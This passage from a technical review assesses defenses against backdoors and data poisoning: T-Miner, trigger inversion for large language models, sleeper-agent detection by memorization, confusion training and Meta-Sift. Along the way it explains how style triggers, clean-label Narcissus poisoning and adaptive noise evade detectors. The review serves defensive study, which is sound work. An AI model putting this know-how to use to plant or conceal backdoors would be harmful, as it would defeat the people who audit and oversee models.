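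The same group wrote these two papers, and the T-Miner scores that Shen and colleagues report for the sixth round are exactly the averages of those in *PICCOLO*. The scores probably come from the same runs, so the papers are not independent evidence against T-Miner. Unlike T-Miner, both newer methods also use some clean sentences. Still, T-Miner's failure to find trigger words is too consistent to blame on a badly chosen threshold.

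Liu and colleagues also tested T-Miner on 103 models that they attribute to its inventors, and it classified 88% correctly. They say this is lower than the published accuracy because the published results cover only a subset of these models. However, they describe the 103 models as GRU networks, which none of the five original tasks used, so their test does not directly replicate the original evaluation.

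### Triggers that are not words

An attacker can also avoid fixed phrases. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) uses a writing style as the trigger. A language model paraphrases each sentence in the chosen style, so the wording varies between texts and T-Miner has no common phrase to recover.

Other attacks use sentence structure as the trigger. One turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the opening clause activates the backdoor. Such triggers often change the vocabulary of the poisoned text as well. Liu and colleagues found that openings such as "when you" were far more common in the poisoned data than in the clean data, so the model learned to react to the words themselves. PICCOLO detected these backdoors with at least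 90% accuracy. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, also argue that much of the reported success of style and syntax attacks comes from something other than the trigger.

This gives word-based detection some chance against them, but T-Miner's generator would first have to find the telltale words, and T-Miner has performed poorly on transformers. The attacks have also become subtler. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) reports success rates above 80% on film reviews using small stylistic attributes as triggers, with 5% of the data poisoned and the poisoned samples correctly labeled.

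### Trigger recovery in large language models

A large language model can produce any text, so the defender often has no short list of target classes to search. Where the harmful output is known or easy to measure, recent methods can recover short fixed triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from promising single tokens and extends them one token at a time. It rejects candidates whose representations resemble those of clean texts in the target class, which addresses the problem that "delicious" caused for T-Miner.

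Length still matters. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several competing methods could often recover the one-token trigger "mb" but did much worse on "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the CSO method on models with up to 12 billion parameters, with backdoors that make answers longer. Both CSO and a simpler baseline always found "seriously" alone. For "Tell me seriously", CSO scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 and the baseline between 7 and 19. (The totals suggest that these scores count trigger tokens over ten runs.)

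An approximate trigger may be enough here too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate the backdoors it studied. Like T-Miner, *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a generator, in this case a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write triggers. But it works from the poisoned training set, which T-Miner's defender doesn't have.

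Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, instead rely on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorize their poisoned samples. They prompt a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then look for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that a trigger causes. The method requires no knowledge of the harmful behavior. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that it produced no false positives on 13 clean models, but that it is aimed at fixed triggers.

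A trigger that is a topic or tone is harder to extract this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor.

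## Using a small clean set, and obtaining one: confusion training and Meta-Sift

SCAn and T-Miner both start from a model that has already learned the backdoor and look for whatever signs it left. Qi and colleagues call this post-hoc and argue that it gives up the defender's main advantage, which is acting after the attacker has committed to the poisoned samples. The defender can train on the data in any way, even one that produces a useless classifier, as long as the resulting model treats poisoned and clean samples differently.

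They state the argument as an optimization problem. A post-hoc defender trains a model θ on the data D by the standard procedure, then looks for the decision rule ξ that catches the most poison within a limit on false positives. A proactive defender also chooses the training procedure A:

max over ξ and A of TPR(ξ, θ), subject to FPR(ξ, θ) ≤ limit and θ = A(D)

The second search includes standard training among its options, so its best result can't be worse than that of the first. But a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't measure the true positive rate, and so can't search for the best procedure. The case for the proactive approach therefore depends on how well a particular procedure works, and Qi and colleagues propose confusion training.

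### Making clean images unlearnable

A backdoor works only if the model can learn the poisoned samples. Confusion training tries to stop the model from learning anything else. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data in the normal way, so that it learns the real classes along with any backdoor. Training then continues for 6,000 steps. Each step combines a batch of suspect samples, with the labels they came with, and a batch from the clean set, with random wrong labels. The loss to minimize is

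ℓ = [ ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) × ℓ(mislabeled clean batch) ] / λ

With λ = 20, the mislabeled batch counts 19 times as much as the suspect one. The method draws new wrong labels at every step because the model could memorize fixed ones. Each clean image gets a label other than the one the backdoored model predicts.

In an idealized example, not taken from the paper, there are ten classes, and the model can recognize what an image shows but can't memorize individual images. The suspect data pulls a clean picture of a frog toward "frog" with a weight of 1/20, or 0.05. The clean set pulls it toward each of the nine wrong labels with a weight of (19/20)/9, or about 0.106. Every wrong label outweighs the right one, so the model no longer fits the image. But the trigger occurs only in the suspect data, where it goes with the target class, so the clean set doesn't counteract that link.

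By the same arithmetic, λ would have to exceed the number of classes. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, each wrong label would get a weight of only 0.023, yet the method worked there too. Part of the reason may be that confusion training runs in six rounds and ranks samples by loss between rounds, so clean samples only need a higher loss than poisoned ones. After each round, the defender keeps the samples with the lowest loss and trains a new model on them. The share kept falls from a half to a fifth, then to a hundredth of the dataset. If all 150 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set remain in the last round, they make up 30% of the 500 images left, up from 0.3% at the start.

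The final model flags every sample in the dataset whose label it still predicts, but only in classes that look contaminated. The method treats a class as contaminated if two normal distributions describe the representations of its fitted and unfitted samples better than one does. Confusion training therefore still makes some use of latent separation. The whole procedure took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures.

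### The benchmark

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 14 attacks and compared it with 14 other defenses. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with smaller ones on ImageNet and on Ember, a dataset of Windows program features for training malware detectors. They repeated the main experiments three times and gave the defender 2,000 clean images.

In all 20 combinations of an attack with CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, confusion training caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After the model was retrained on the cleaned data, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. None of the other defenses was as consistent. SPECTRE, the strongest of these on CIFAR-10, caught at least 77.8% of the poisoned samples in every attack there, but none in four of the nine attacks on GTSRB.

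On ImageNet, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean images are harder to memorize in a larger, more complicated dataset, but the low false positive rate may simply reflect class size. Each ImageNet class holds about 0.1% of the images, so if the method flags images from only one class, its false positive rate will be about 0.1% even if it discards every clean image in that class.

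Detection is worse with a smaller clean set. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose to as much as 21.4%, and the share of Adap-Patch poison caught fell to 84.3%. A small clean set represents the real classes less well, so the random labels disrupt those classes less. Models retrained on the remaining data still reached at least 91.7% accuracy, and the attacks succeeded at most 5.2% of the time, so a defender with plenty of data may accept losing the clean images wrongly removed.

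Confusion training was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to these networks being harder to train. The failures occurred even though they had tuned the settings for each network, which would be difficult for a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned. A defender can avoid the problem by cleaning the data with ResNet-18 and then training a different model on it. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained this way reached about 80% accuracy, and the backdoors did not work.

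### Triggers that resemble the target class

For their adaptive tests, Qi and colleagues looked for backdoors that would be hard to learn once the model could no longer recognize the real classes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted class to the next one in the list, so the model has to recognize the original class to apply the backdoor. Confusion training caught 86.6% of these poisoned samples. It caught 83.6% in a second test, where the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no foreign pattern. After retraining, the two attacks succeeded 5.7% and 7.2% of the time, respectively.

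Both results are below the 94% of the main benchmark, and neither attack was a very demanding test. Qi and colleagues picked existing attacks that seemed likely to challenge confusion training, but whose triggers had not been optimized against it. The paper states that the method has no guarantee and that these tests may inspire stronger attacks.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave confusion training a stronger test using Narcissus, a clean-label attack that Zeng, Pan and others had developed. Narcissus optimizes a faint pattern to act as a feature of the target class and adds it to a few images that already belong to that class. Poisoning 25 images, or 0.05% of CIFAR-10, gave an attack success rate of 98%. Confusion training caught three of the 25 poisoned images (12%) and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones.

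Correct labels alone can't explain the failure, because confusion training had caught every poisoned image in the benchmark's two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. A more likely cause is that the trigger resembles the target class. If clean images share the features that the trigger imitates, their random labels weaken the backdoor too. Another possible cause is that confusion training discards the samples with the highest loss, and Gao and colleagues' loss curves show that the Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean ones even in ordinary training. The poison rate was also half the lowest that Qi and colleagues had tried.

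Gao and colleagues were promoting their own detector, Telltale, but they don't seem to have put confusion training at a disadvantage. In their tests, confusion training caught 96.8% of the poisoned samples in a source-specific attack and 93.5% in Adap-Blend, close to the original results. On unpoisoned data, it wrongly flagged 6.6% of the images, compared with 2.2% in the benchmark.

Telltale records each sample's loss throughout training, drops the part before the model converges, and compresses the rest. It then applies a Fourier transform and clusters the samples. It caught about 96% of the Narcissus images with 0.6% false positives, while ASSET, the detector from Pan and colleagues, caught 90.7%. Telltale also has the advantage of needing no clean set. The adaptive attack in the Telltale paper was Adap-Blend, which targets latent separation, so there is little evidence of how Telltale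 would perform against an attacker who tries to imitate the loss curves of clean samples.

### How pure a clean set has to be

In the benchmark, the clean set came from the official test images, so it was certain to be clean and closely matched the training data. A company that scrapes or buys all its data has no such source. Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when a few bad samples get into the clean set. Besides the detector that a single poisoned image disabled, they tested four defenses:

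| Defense | Purpose | Bad samples in the clean set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Detect backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve (50% is chance) | 99.9% | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% |
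| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that less than 1% contamination causes severe damage, but strictly this is true only of I-BAU. Defenses vary a great deal in their sensitivity, and SCAn tolerated a clean set with 17% poison.

Confusion training was not among the defenses in this test, but contamination would hurt it by breaking the trigger's link to the target class. A triggered image in the clean set would get a new wrong label at every step, with 19 times the weight of the suspect data. That label would never be the target class, because confusion training avoids the label the backdoored model predicts, and the model predicts the target class for triggered images.

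Suppose the clean set in the idealized example has the same share of triggered images as the suspect data, as a random draw would on average. The trigger then points to the target class with a weight of 0.05 and to every other class with 0.106, just as the content of a clean image does, so the method can no longer distinguish the two. At a poison rate of 0.3%, this takes six triggered images in a clean set of 2,000, while one is more than enough in a clean set of 250.

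### Selecting clean images by hand or by outlier score

Checking images by hand is an unreliable way to get a clean set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labeling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The experts missed 8.3% of the images with only a wrong label, 10.8% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label, and more than 86% of those with the right label but a changed image. They also rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

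For triggered images with wrong labels, these error rates leave about 11 poisoned images among the 829 that pass inspection, or 1.3%, which is more than it took to disable I-BAU. For clean-label attacks, about 9.5% of the accepted images would be poisoned, hardly less than before inspection. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones.

Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic methods that score how unusual each image is and keep the least unusual ones. One was based on Spectral Signatures, and others used the loss early in training or the distance from a typical image of the class. No method selected more than 94 clean images out of 100 from the target class, and some did worse than a random draw. Against Narcissus, all 100 images selected by one method were poisoned.

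### Splitting the dataset against itself

Meta-Sift relies on the premise that a model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned data badly. A clean-trained model has no reason to call a stop sign with a sticker a speed-limit sign, so its loss on that sample is high. Zeng and colleagues therefore look for a split of the dataset D into a training part B and a held-out part, such that a model trained on B has the highest possible loss on the rest:

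B* = argmax over B of Σ L(θ*(B), *z*), summed over all *z* in D but not in B

where θ*(B) = argmin over θ of Σ L(θ, *z*), summed over all *z* in B

subject to |B₁| = … = |B_K| and |B₁| + … + |B_K| ≥ (1 − ε)|D|

L is the prediction loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, B_k is the part of B in class *k*, K is the number of classes, and ε is an upper limit on the share of poison, normally 0.5. The problem has two levels because every candidate split requires its own trained model. The size limit is needed because the outer sum would otherwise tend to grow with every sample moved to the held-out part.

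Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one side. A small network S, with parameters ψ, computes the weight from the sample's loss Lᵢ:

ψ* = argmax over ψ of Σ (1 − S(Lᵢ; ψ)) Lᵢ, with the losses taken at θ*(ψ)

where θ*(ψ) = argmin over θ of Σ S(Lᵢ; ψ) Lᵢ

Meta-Sift trains the model on samples with high weights and tests it on samples with low weights. It first goes through the data once with all weights equal to 1. In a second pass, for each batch, it makes a trial update of the model, adjusts S according to the effect on the outer sum, and then updates the model with the new weights. This version drops the explicit size limits and relies on the high starting weights and short training to keep most samples in the training part. At the end, Meta-Sift selects a fixed number of samples from each class.

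Meta-Sift repeats the training five times, scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, averages the weights, and selects the images with the highest averages. In a test with a sticker-type attack on CIFAR-10, it could select about 5,170 images before the first poisoned one, but only 280 without altering the images. The five outlier methods reached at most 150, with or without the alterations.

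### How well the selection holds up

When set to select 1,000 images, Meta-Sift included no poisoned ones in any of the main tests, which covered up to twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, the face collection PubFig and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. It also succeeded against Narcissus, possibly because the high loss that hinders confusion training helps Meta-Sift. With the selected images as its clean set, I-BAU reduced the success rate of a sticker-type attack on GTSRB to 10.7%, compared with 12.6% for a truly clean set and 96.6% for a random draw from the poisoned data.

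Larger selections are more likely to include poisoned images. On GTSRB, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had only changed labels, but precision began to fall at about 2,000 for attacks such as Narcissus. Zeng and colleagues put the safe size at about 5% of the dataset, which is enough for most defenses but too little to train a good model directly.

Meta-Sift also requires clean samples to outnumber poisoned ones in every class. When half of the samples were poisoned, its selection contained 24% to 63% as many poisoned images as a random draw. Zeng and colleagues consider such an attack impractical, noting that poisoning most of the data behind CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, would mean controlling 200 million of them. But an attacker needs a majority only in the target class. In Qi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a poison rate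 of 1% meant about 12,800 poisoned images in a class with some 1,300 clean ones. Confusion training handled those attacks, which would have violated Meta-Sift's assumption.

The other adaptive tests added noise to the poisoned images. In one version, the noise made a model trained on clean data predict the poisoned images' labels almost perfectly, lowering its average loss on them from 5.1 to 0.0015. In the other, the noise raised the weights that five already trained copies of Meta-Sift gave the poisoned images, until those copies selected only poisoned images for the target class. After retraining on the altered data, Meta-Sift selected only clean images in both cases. However, the noise cut the Narcissus backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so only the sticker-type backdoor, which still worked about 90% of the time, was a serious test. The attacker also optimized the noise only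 once. An attacker could retrain Meta-Sift on the altered images and adjust the noise again, but Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack of this kind exists.

Qi and colleagues mention Meta-Sift as a possible source of clean data for confusion training, but neither paper tests the combination. Even a pure set from Meta-Sift might not be suitable, because Meta-Sift favors images that remain easy to classify after cropping and blurring, while confusion training needs a clean set that represents the whole range of normal images. If the set lacks unusual images, the random labels may not disrupt the model's predictions on them, and the method could mistakenly flag more of them as poisoned.
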